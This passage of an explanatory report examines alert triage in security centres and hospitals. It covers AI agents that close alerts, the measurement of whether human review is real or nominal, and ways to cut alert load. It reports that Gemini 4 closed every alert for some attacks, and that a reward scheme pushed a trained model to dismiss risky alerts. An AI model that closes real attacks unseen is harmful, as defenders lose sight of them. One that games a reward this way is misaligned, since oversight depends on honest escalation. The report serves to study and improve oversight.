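Newer models can still close alerts for real attacks. Canale tested Google's Gemini 4 on a simulated two-day period in which 39 attacks had each set off at least one alert. Gemini 4 removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the attacks. Canale then built a system that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it reported high confidence. In three simulated periods, the model lost none of the 127 attacks that earlier stages had detected, but it lost four in three new periods.

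A developer can also make a model too willing to close alerts without meaning to. When Canale trained a smaller model, it earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending one to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned half a point for sending one to review. If *p* is the chance that an alert concerns an attack, the average rewards are:

closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

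review: 0.5*p*

Closing an alert brings a higher average reward whenever *p*, the chance that the alert is an attack, is below 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would therefore close an alert with a 39 per cent chance of being an attack. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43 to 86 per cent of alerts about attack types it had not seen, compared with 36 per cent before. Canale suggests that the reward is a likely cause but could not test this directly.

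### Two other tests of agents

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services tested its own agent on 794 cases that replay patterns from real incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9 per cent) but wrongly treated 85 of 319 false alarms (26.6 per cent) as attacks. The researchers say human analysts typically miss 10 to 15 per cent of attacks and wrongly escalate 20 to 30 per cent of false alarms. They attribute those figures only to "SOC operational data", so the comparison with people is weak.

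Attacks made up 60 per cent of these cases, far more than in a normal queue. If nearly all of the 1,000 daily alerts in the previous section's SOC were harmless, an agent with this false-alarm rate would escalate about 266, too many for a team with time to review 144. At AIDA's rate, it would escalate about 12. Two agents with almost the same miss rate can therefore leave people with very different workloads, although this comparison doesn't show which system is better because they faced different alerts.

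Begimher and colleagues also checked whether the agent had investigated or had only reworded the alert. In the attack cases, it found 41.9 per cent of the facts that experts had identified as requiring a search beyond the alert. The agent did investigate, but incompletely, and its verdicts were right far more often than its account of events was complete.

*CORTEX*, from George Mason University and the security company Fluency Security, used several thousand real investigations. In its system, specialised agents check different aspects of an alert, and the alert is escalated if any of them finds reason to. The reported false-positive rate was 14.2 per cent, compared with 24.9 per cent for a single agent using the same tools, but the system took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds.

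The results omit the share of alerts needing action that the system missed. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, rose from 0.66 to 0.78. With a score of 0.78, the system could have missed anywhere from none to 36 per cent of these alerts. According to the paper, the false-positive rate was calculated from alerts that the system had dismissed. Taken literally, this would mean that 14.2 per cent of the dismissed alerts had needed action, so the figure would measure missed threats instead of false alarms.

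### Makers' figures from live use

Microsoft and Google have published figures on how much work their agents do, but these figures do not show how many attacks the agents close by mistake.

Bono (2025), a Microsoft researcher, ran a randomised trial of the company's agent for phishing emails, which Microsoft has since expanded into the Security Alert Triage Agent. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as analysts without it, and their verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate by the trial's measure. They spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails and did not simply accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious. This is good evidence that an agent can direct attention to the right cases. But the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and the trial's finding that analysts did not simply accept its verdicts applies only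 to emails it judged malicious.

In its announcement of the expanded agent, Microsoft (2026) wrote that the earlier version "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts" than analysts working alone. This is a much stronger claim than saying that analysts find malicious emails 6.5 times as fast, since a faster analyst does not necessarily find 6.5 times as many in total. If a queue contains 20 malicious emails and an unaided analyst would eventually find 15, an agent can add at most five.

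In June 2026 Google Cloud reported that its triage agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts. The agent cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds, according to TechInformed's account of the announcement. At 30 minutes each, people would have needed 2.5 million hours, or roughly 1,400 years of full-time work. Google says analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". Closing an alert can be one of these if the alert is about a real attack, even though it may not seem like one.

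CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* (July 2026) describes a triage model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict. The company says this improves accuracy and lets the software handle more alerts without a person. It also says the written reasoning helps analysts evaluate a verdict, though they can do this only for the alerts they open.

### For and against open delegation

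The main argument for letting software close alerts openly is that people would never have examined most of them. Google Cloud says its agent can process alerts that "might otherwise go untriaged". When most alerts go unread, even a mediocre agent can be a clear improvement. With a random ranking, analysts in the SOC with 1,000 alerts a day open 14 per cent of the alerts about real attacks. The worst design in ALERT-BENCH escalated about 30 per cent of attack alerts, and the simplest escalated 60 per cent.

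That comparison depends on the ranking being poor. If the ranking already brought every attack alert to the analysts, an agent that first closed 40 per cent of those alerts would do serious harm. A SOC could limit the harm from the agent's mistakes by letting it close only alerts that the analysts would not have reached anyway.

It would still lose something, because an unopened alert remains visibly unfinished. A manager can count it, and an analyst who finds a stolen password on Thursday may go back to Monday's unopened login alert. The analyst has less reason to look at an alert that software has marked as a false positive. That alert may also disappear from the uninvestigated rate if the SOC counts software verdicts as analyst verdicts.

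Supporters can reply that the agent leaves a better record than a hurried analyst does. Many of the analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested could not explain their correct verdicts, whereas Microsoft's agent records its evidence and steps for every alert. An analyst who returns to an alert could at least see what the agent checked. But the record helps only if someone opens it, and a reader may think three searches that found nothing were thorough without asking whether they were the right searches.

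Another objection is that software repeats its mistakes. If one analyst misjudges an unusual login, a colleague may judge the next one correctly. A single model may misjudge both, and the same model may serve thousands of organisations. When Canale ran one triage test twice with the same settings, the model gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts. Consistency is useful when the verdict is right, but an attacker who finds a kind of activity for which the model closes alerts can use it again.

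The usual reply is that most attacks set off several different alerts, so the software only has to get one of them right. AACT's record supports this, since it completely missed only two incidents that Sophos knows of in six months. In Canale's test with Gemini 4, however, the model closed every alert for almost a third of the detected attacks. Some attacks, such as the cryptocurrency mining in Illinois, also set off only one alert.

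Open delegation makes it possible to hold someone responsible. Sophos sets AACT's threshold according to the share of missed alerts the user will accept, so a manager can state that share and defend it. But a manager can honestly accept an error rate only if someone has measured it, which requires people to carefully review some of the alerts the software closed.

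## How to tell whether human review is real

Measuring errors matters as much when people handle the alerts themselves, but research on alert fatigue offers little guidance on how to do it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present.

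In that review, published in 2017, Kane-Gill and colleagues used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. This assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue, even when the alerts are useful. They proposed that future studies count inappropriate overrides per alert, and check separately for high mental workload or a loss of sensitivity to alerts. Few researchers collect the necessary data. Twelve of the 22 reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported the override rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

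Ray and colleagues propose a different measure: a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences. Dismissing a useless alert counts as an appropriate response. The fall has to be sustained because a busy month could cause a brief one. Ray and colleagues describe the measure as hypothetical until someone tests it.

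*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* still defines alert fatigue partly by elevated override rates. Under that definition, a doctor who gets 100 warnings and rightly dismisses the 95 useless ones could count as fatigued. A clinician who told Newton and colleagues that updating a patient's resuscitation status was "not a priority" when opening the chart for something else could count as fatigued too.

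Ray and colleagues give an example that counts against this definition. In an earlier study, prescribers made the most inappropriate overrides on drug interaction warnings, but they overrode other types of warning more often. Fatigue should have produced similar override rates for every type. The prescribers may instead have underestimated how serious interactions were, in which case clearer information about severity would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

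Checking for a drop from a baseline will miss a team that has never reviewed its alerts properly. A new nurse who learns on the first day to click through every pop-up, for example, has no earlier period of careful review to compare against.

### Two reviewers with similar override rates

Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and 20 of them are correct. Reviewer A escalates 50 at random and catches one of the 20, the number expected by chance. Reviewer B escalates 65, and 16 of those are correct.

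| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 95% | 93.5% |
| Correct alerts escalated (hit rate) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False alerts escalated (false-alarm rate) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Appropriate responses to all alerts | 93.2% | 94.7% |

A and B have almost the same override rate, but A's overrides are no better than random, while B finds most of the real problems.

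The rate of appropriate responses hides the difference too. If B grew tired and started dismissing all 1,000 alerts unread, B's rate would rise from 94.7 to 98 per cent, and the measure that Ray and colleagues propose would show an improvement. A similar measure from Ndichu and colleagues, which subtracts an analyst's accuracy later in a shift from their accuracy at the start, has the same flaw. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating separate rates for correct and false alerts.

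Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of reviewer discrimination, called d-prime. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. For the two reviewers:

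A: *d′* = −1.64 − (−1.64) = 0

B: *d′* = 0.84 − (−1.64) = about 2.5

A d-prime of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell correct alerts from false ones, or does not try. A separate number, the criterion, measures general reluctance to escalate. If B became more reluctant and escalated only 10 of the correct alerts and about 6 of the false ones, d-prime would still be about 2.5, although the override rate would have risen to 98.4 per cent. B would now miss half the real problems because of a stricter standard for escalating, even though B could recognise them as well as before.

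The doctors who confirmed 71 per cent of correct TREWS sepsis alerts and 25 per cent of false ones had a d-prime of about 1.2. The analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested had a d-prime of about 2.1.

People can do much worse when they judge advice from an AI system. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong, a d-prime of only about 0.4. They usually kept their own answer rather than deferring to the AI, but they were poor at recognising when to change it.

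### When the score does the discriminating

Reviewer B's good result, a d-prime of 2.5, does not prove that B read the alerts. If the 65 alerts B escalated were the same ones the software had marked as high severity, B could have achieved this result by escalating everything marked high and closing the rest unread.

To rule this out, an organisation can compare how B handles correct and false alerts that have the same score. If B only follows the label, B escalates all 65 high-severity alerts (16 correct, 49 false) and closes all 935 low-severity alerts (4 correct, 931 false), so B's discrimination within each group is zero.

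A more direct test is to change the score while keeping the facts the same. Researchers give past cases with known outcomes to comparable reviewers and randomly assign whether each reviewer sees a case scored high or low. The table shows how often four imaginary reviewers might escalate such cases.

| Reviewer | Attack marked high | Attack marked low | Harmless event marked high | Harmless event marked low |
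|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the score | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the case and ignores the score | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Weighs both | 95% | 60% | 15% | 2% |
| Chooses at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A score can influence a reviewer without replacing their judgement. If high scores are more often correct, a reviewer who weighs both the score and the evidence will reasonably escalate a high-scoring alert on weaker evidence than a low-scoring one. But that reviewer still treats attacks and harmless events differently when they carry the same label, while a reviewer who just follows the score treats them alike.

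Wrong scores can mislead even experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. But people who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they would at the end of a shift, and a hospital can't show staff false scores for real patients. The Stanford study avoided both problems by comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold, but its findings apply only to patients near that threshold.

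### How much of the outcome comes from the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much a person contributes to the outcome beyond what the system's output already determines. When the person makes the final choice, the formula is:

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the system's output. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the action, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer would be about it. If the person chooses between two actions with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, then:

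*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H*(*X*) is 1 bit when both actions are equally likely and 0 when the action is certain. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observer knows the system's output.

Suppose software recommends escalating 50 alerts and closing another 50. A reviewer rejects five recommendations of each kind, so they still escalate 50 alerts, and the uncertainty about their action, *H*(*X*), is 1 bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict the reviewer's action 90 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the reviewer's responsibility is 47 per cent. A reviewer who accepted every recommendation would have zero responsibility.

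The responsibility measure does not show whether the person's contribution is any good. Reviewer A, who escalates at random without regard to the score, has a responsibility of 100 per cent and a d-prime of 0. Reviewer B, who copies the severity label, has a responsibility of 0 and a d-prime of 2.5. An organisation that measured only responsibility could mistake A for a careful reviewer, and one that measured only d-prime could make the same mistake about B.

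Douer and Meyer also calculated how much a perfectly rational person would contribute when approving the actions of an autonomous weapon. When the system's d-prime was more than twice the person's, the person's responsibility fell below 20 per cent, because the person did best by following the system most of the time. The calculation assumes that the person knows how accurate the system is, that the two use independent information, and that neither changes over time. Few hospitals or SOCs could be sure of meeting all these conditions.

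People sometimes contribute more to a decision than they should. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to pick out defective items, which tended to be longer than intact ones. An automated system showed its own classification of each item with a red or green light. When the lengths were hard to tell apart (a d-prime of 1) and the system was accurate (2.3), a rational student would have had a responsibility of 12 per cent, but the students averaged 46 per cent. With the system's help they achieved a d-prime of 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. In the other three combinations of student and system accuracy, responsibility was within 13 percentage points of the prediction.

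These figures are averages over many decisions. An investigator examining one accident would need a version of the measure that applies to single past events, such as the one in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023).

### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Review time is easier to measure than how well reviewers tell correct alerts from false ones, because software can log it and nobody has to establish which alerts were correct. The best-known example is PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the US health insurer Cigna that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. PxDx compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as a reason for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial.

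According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they signed in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

An average can hide some careful reviews, but it limits how many there could have been. Even if all the other claims took no time at all, at most one claim in 200, or 1,500 of the 300,000, could have had four minutes. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes as the handling time for a prior authorisation, a request for approval before treatment, according to a later ProPublica report that the campaign group PNHP reposted. Those requests may be more complicated than PxDx claims, but at most 4 per cent of claims could have had even 30 seconds. If the documents are right, the doctors cannot have read the patient's file before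 most of these denials.

The review times do not prove that the denials were wrong. If the list of accepted diagnoses was sound, a doctor who spent four minutes on a claim might have denied it too.

Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. In a fuller statement, Cigna said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, was used only after treatment, and automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims it checked. A physician could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal. Cigna said the software only matched codes and used no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and that its medical directors reviewed the claims that did not match. Alan Muney, a former executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

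Most of Cigna's points concern the software, but a simple rule can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as a complex model can. The 94 per cent figure covers claims that no doctor needed to see. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica reports how often a medical director looked at a mismatch and decided to pay, which would be the most helpful figure.

Appeals are a poor substitute for that figure, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal. One man whose blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it. His case shows that the process could make a mistake, but one case can't establish how often it did.

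Some patients sued Cigna. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that where a plan promised a decision by a medical director, Cigna could not meet that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court had to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage, and it found that three of the patients had never had a claim go through PxDx. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and trial was set for November 2027. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

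Review time is most useful as a minimum threshold. If a competent person needs 40 seconds just to read the relevant records, a reviewer whose log is full of two-second decisions did not read them. Such a quick decision may still be right, for example when an analyst recognises the company's own network scanner. A long review proves even less, since the reviewer may have left the alert open during a phone call or spent ten minutes looking only for evidence that supported the score.

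### Planted cases

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which alerts were correct. One solution is to put cases with known answers into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends repeating such tests over time and measuring how many planted faults reviewers can find without the machine's help.

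Planted test cases should include some attacks with low severity scores and some harmless events with high ones. If every planted attack has a high score, an analyst who simply follows the score will catch them all.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted attacks could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such attacks, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Planting many more would make attacks more common in the queue. People check alarms more readily when more of them are correct, so the test could overstate how well reviewers normally perform. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, which cover only the failures the designers thought of. In a hospital, staff reviewing an invented patient record would have no patient to examine.

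*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A person who never overrules a machine with known errors is not reviewing it. For example, someone who accepts 1,000 decisions from a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time has let about 20 errors through. But an override rate of 2 per cent would not prove that the review was real, because a reviewer who overruled 2 per cent of decisions at random would, on average, correct fewer than one of the 20 errors and turn about 20 correct decisions into wrong ones.

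### Audits of closed and unflagged cases

In an audit, a second reviewer carefully examines a sample of real cases, preferably without seeing the score or the first verdict. Otherwise, the audit may only measure how readily the second reviewer agrees.

The sample has to include dismissed alerts. If a SOC checked only the 65 alerts that reviewer B escalated, it would learn that 16 were correct but not that B had missed four others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where the person agreed with the system, because rubber-stamping would occur there.

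Missed cases can be hard to find because they are rare. Reviewer A dismissed 950 alerts, including 19 that were real. An audit of 100 of those dismissals would find about two of the 19 on average, but about one time in eight it would find none. For Reviewer B, who missed only four, the same audit would find none nearly two times in three. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer was careful. Auditing 500 dismissals would separate the two reviewers much better, but would take 83 hours at ten minutes each. A SOC can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the alert types most likely to be real.

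An audit's result also depends on what counts as a mistake, which partly explains why the teams that judged overridden drug interaction warnings reached such different conclusions.

None of this covers cases that never raised an alert. A reviewer could catch all 20 correct alerts while the software missed 40 other problems. Hospitals can sample unflagged patients fairly easily. At Michigan, about 5 per cent of the hospitalisations without an alert involved sepsis, so checking 100 of them would find about five. A SOC has almost no chance of finding one missed attack among a million network events by random sampling, so it has to learn from attacks discovered in other ways.

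### A criterion for nominal review

Human review of a class of cases is nominal if the reviewer is as likely to uphold a false alert as a correct one with the same score, or if the reviewer's decision cannot change the outcome. An organisation can test for the first problem by comparing how often reviewers uphold correct alerts (the hit rate) and false ones (the false-alarm rate) within each score band, using enough planted or audited cases to detect a difference that matters. The two rates will be equal if the reviewer dismisses everything, upholds everything or chooses at random.

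*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control but weaken the control itself. The criterion lets organisations test for this, but it sets a lower standard than *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which defines effective oversight as reducing the occurrence and severity of harms. The students who did worse than the coloured light used their own judgement, so their review was real but not effective.

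In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who approves every output without real judgement does not provide effective oversight.

The criterion is hardest to apply when a reviewer rarely intervenes because the system is usually right. Suppose software recommends closing 900 alerts and escalating 100, and it is wrong about five of the closures. A careful reviewer overrules four of the five and nothing else. This reviewer has caught 80 per cent of the software's errors, but agrees with it 99.6 per cent of the time and has a responsibility of about 8 per cent by Douer and Meyer's formula. A colleague who approves everything unread agrees 100 per cent of the time. Their logs differ in only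 four of 1,000 entries, so the organisation would need to plant more errors to tell the two apart reliably. It would also have to repeat the test, because a long run of correct recommendations can make a careful reviewer stop checking.

Review can be real for some alerts and nominal for others, and an average over the whole queue would hide the difference. An analyst who investigates every high-severity alert and closes the rest unread may have a good d-prime overall, but will never pass a real attack with a low score to a colleague.

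A reviewer may also have little information besides the score, as can happen to analysts at outsourced SOCs. If they can only follow the severity level, the review is nominal however hard they work, and the arrangement is at fault. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who carry the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails.

Nominal review can still produce the right decisions, as it probably does when an analyst closes the network scanner's nightly alerts unread.

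## What reduces the load and restores judgement

A hospital or SOC whose reviewers cannot keep up can remove useless alerts, send alerts to someone better placed to judge them, or employ people to screen them. It can also raise the alert threshold until reviewers have time for the alerts that remain, or openly let software close some of them. With each remedy, people stop seeing some cases, so its value depends partly on which cases those are.

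### Removing bad alerts

A few kinds of alert often cause much of the load. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, looked for them. The team counted overrides of about 1,500 kinds of pop-up between January and June 2023, leaving out drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of the overrides. The team then asked a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff why each of the worst alerts existed and why people dismissed it.

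The panel could explain faults that were only partly visible in the counts. The most frequent pop-up, with 13 per cent of all overrides, was a warning to doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's home medicines. It appeared when a doctor opened the medicines list before the pharmacist had finished with it. A suicide-risk alert for nurses relied on the patient's list of known problems instead of the reason for admission, so an old diagnosis of depression could set it off.

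Another alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. It began firing much more often in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking, although nobody had changed the alert at that point. Its designers had meant it for infection-control staff, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses, who felt that the task was not theirs. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to infection-control staff only.

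A high override rate would have been a poor reason to delete these alerts. Nurses overrode the suicide-risk alert 98 per cent of the time, but they still acted on it about 2,700 times in six months. Correcting its trigger could remove many of the useless alerts and keep most of those responses. Four of the eight worst long-standing alerts existed for regulatory reasons, which limits what a hospital can switch off. Al Wahsh and colleagues report no patient outcomes and no override figures from after the corrections.

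Allergy warnings may be easier to remove automatically, because the record often shows that the patient has taken the drug before. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 such warnings from one year at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them. Fewer than one in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest a related drug. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52 per cent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. The paper suggests that software could suppress 52 to 70 per cent of the warnings.

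The lower figure has much better support. If a patient received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't show that the patient tolerated the drug, because the researchers did not check how the patient responded.

Prescribers accepted only 1,074 warnings, and 718 of them concerned a drug the patient had received before, which is another reason for caution. Suppressing every warning of that kind would have removed two-thirds of the accepted warnings, perhaps including some for patients who had reacted badly the last time. Masud and colleagues suggest instead showing the patient's history with the drug in a notice that doesn't interrupt the order. They would make exceptions for drugs such as vancomycin, which can cause a reaction in someone who has tolerated it before. They did not switch off any warnings, so the effect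 on patients is unknown.

### When acceptance rises and fewer cases get help

*Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how a hospital group in Singapore reworked seven of its live pop-up alerts. A committee of clinicians, pharmacists and technical staff reviewed alert counts and sought informal feedback. It stopped reminding nurses to review allergies, for instance, because nurses there had no authority to do so. It also added dentists, whom the software had left out by mistake. Every new alert needed a clinical leader and an evaluation plan.

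Between 2018 and 2021 the median number of pop-ups a month fell by 60 per cent, from 297,178 to 120,093, although the number of different alerts grew from 54 to 360. The share of pop-ups that staff acted on rose from 8 to 54.7 per cent. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital in Tennessee that also suppressed or filtered drug interaction warnings and reduced interruptions by 40 per cent.

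Removing alerts can raise the acceptance rate, the share of alerts that staff act on, even as fewer patients with a real problem get a response. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 alerts, 50 of them correct, and staff act on 40 correct alerts and 60 false ones. The acceptance rate is 10 per cent. The hospital then removes 800 alerts, including 20 correct ones, and staff act on 25 of the remaining 30 correct alerts and on 35 false ones. The acceptance rate rises to 30 per cent, but the number of patients with a real problem who get a response falls from 40 to 25.

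The number of responses is therefore more informative than the rate, but the Singapore figures for it conflict. The overall rates imply that staff acted on about 24,000 pop-ups a month before the programme and 66,000 after it. However, pop-ups from the seven reworked alerts made up 81 per cent of the original volume, and Ng and colleagues report that staff had acted on 32.6 per cent of them. That would be about 79,000 responses a month to those seven alerts, more than three times the total implied for all alerts. If the larger figure is right, the number of responses fell. The programme clearly reduced interruptions, but these data do not show whether staff responded to more of the alerts that mattered.

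Ng and colleagues looked for harm, and staff reported no serious event linked to the changes. One alert the committee removed was a reminder about urinary catheters in place for more than three days. Catheter infections per 1,000 days of use later rose from 3.39 to 4.26 in intensive care and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the community hospital. Neither increase was statistically significant, so both could easily be due to chance, and the pandemic had changed much else in between. But a rise of a quarter to a third is not evidence that removing the reminder was safe.

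### Changing the form and the recipient

Redesigning a pop-up seems to help less than sending the warning to a different person. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of drug warnings. In 22 of these, researchers checked patients' records to see whether the prescription changed. In one study, the acceptance rate was 18 per cent when measured by clicks inside the pop-up and 47 per cent when measured from the records, though doctors might have made some of those changes without a warning. Prescribers accepted 38.7 per cent of advice delivered in interrupting pop-ups and 61.6 per cent of advice delivered in other ways.

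Hussain and colleagues found no sign that prescribers accepted more warnings when designers sorted them into severity tiers, added shortcuts for common corrections or required a reason for an override. The tiers at the Shanghai hospital did affect prescriptions, but the top tier left doctors no choice, and the Hussain review excluded such alerts.

Forcing doctors to answer an alert raises the response rate without necessarily improving their decisions. *Impact of a "Chart Closure" Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* describes a reminder about blood pressure drugs at clinics in Los Angeles. Doctors responded to 6 of 105 alerts when they could ignore them, and to 122 of 179 when they had to answer before closing the patient's chart. Clicking a reason for dismissing the alert counted as a response.

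Sending warnings to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber, was the only design that seemed to raise acceptance. A pharmacist can drop an irrelevant warning, explain a relevant one and choose a good moment to call. The evidence comes from only four studies, mostly about antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors may find advice on those subjects more useful. Few of the studies in the review reported both acceptance and patient outcomes.

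Filtering also changes what the acceptance rate measures. If a pharmacist receives 100 warnings and passes on 20, and the doctor accepts 15, the doctor's acceptance rate is 75 per cent, but only the pharmacist has judged the other 80 warnings. In San Diego, where sepsis alerts go to nurses first, Boussina and colleagues report that nurses passed about 55 per cent of them to a physician. The remaining 45 per cent went no further, so the quality of review depended on the time and information those nurses had.

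The benefit may last only as long as people keep working at it. *Reducing the receipt of contraindicated medications in patients with Parkinson disease* describes a pop-up alert about drugs these patients should avoid. The rate at which patients received these drugs nearly halved in the first three months, when pharmacists were more involved and prescribers more responsive. The reduction was much smaller over the next nine months.

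### Nurses who screen alerts

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, uses remote nurses to screen alerts about ward patients who may be deteriorating. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works at Kaiser's hospitals in northern California. Every hour a model estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Ward staff do not see the score. When the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8 per cent, a remote nurse reads the chart and calls the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who has no regular patients. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who decides what to do. The remote nurse then follows the case to make sure the hospital completes the agreed steps.

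A patient who has just reached the threshold has a 92 per cent chance of having neither event in the next 12 hours. Busy ward nurses might soon learn to dismiss such alerts, but the remote nurses have time to check them. *What do we do after the pilot is done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that the programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year from 21 hospitals, or 44 a day. Even a single remote nurse on duty would have an average of 33 minutes for each.

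Escobar and colleagues measured deaths, so their study is the best evidence for any of the remedies. Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in turn between 2016 and 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays that led to an alert with 28,462 in which the patient reached the alert threshold before the hospital had joined the programme. After adjustment for illness and other differences, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16 per cent lower with the programme (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 22). They estimate that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year.

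The programme may not fully explain the lower death rate. Kaiser chose most hospitals' place in the rollout for practical reasons rather than at random, and the researchers found no clear change in treatment that would account for the difference. They could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture contributed. They also cite a smaller randomised trial of deterioration alerts, in which patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die in hospital.

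Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) report a result closer to Kaiser's in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*. After a UK hospital began automatically sending abnormal vital signs from two wards to a rapid-response team, deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

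At Kaiser's threshold, the model flags only 49 per cent of patients who deteriorate, leaving the rest to ordinary ward care. About 5,600 hospital deaths occurred during the 504,889 stays that never reached the threshold, roughly as many as in the much smaller flagged group. Escobar and colleagues checked whether attention to flagged patients had harmed the others, and found no increase in deaths among unflagged patients. Any hospital that redirects staff towards patients with high scores should make the same check.

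### The work behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave a similar screening job to rapid-response nurses, who already had other duties. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier alerts at Duke had tired staff without improving outcomes. So when the hospital launched its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018, it sent the results to these nurses instead of emergency department staff.

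The nurse sees every emergency patient on a tablet, reads the charts of those who meet the sepsis criteria or are at high risk, and phones the senior emergency doctor. No patient goes on the treatment list until that doctor has made an independent judgement. The first version had a "snooze" setting that hid a patient for 12 hours. The designers removed it so that every patient would stay visible.

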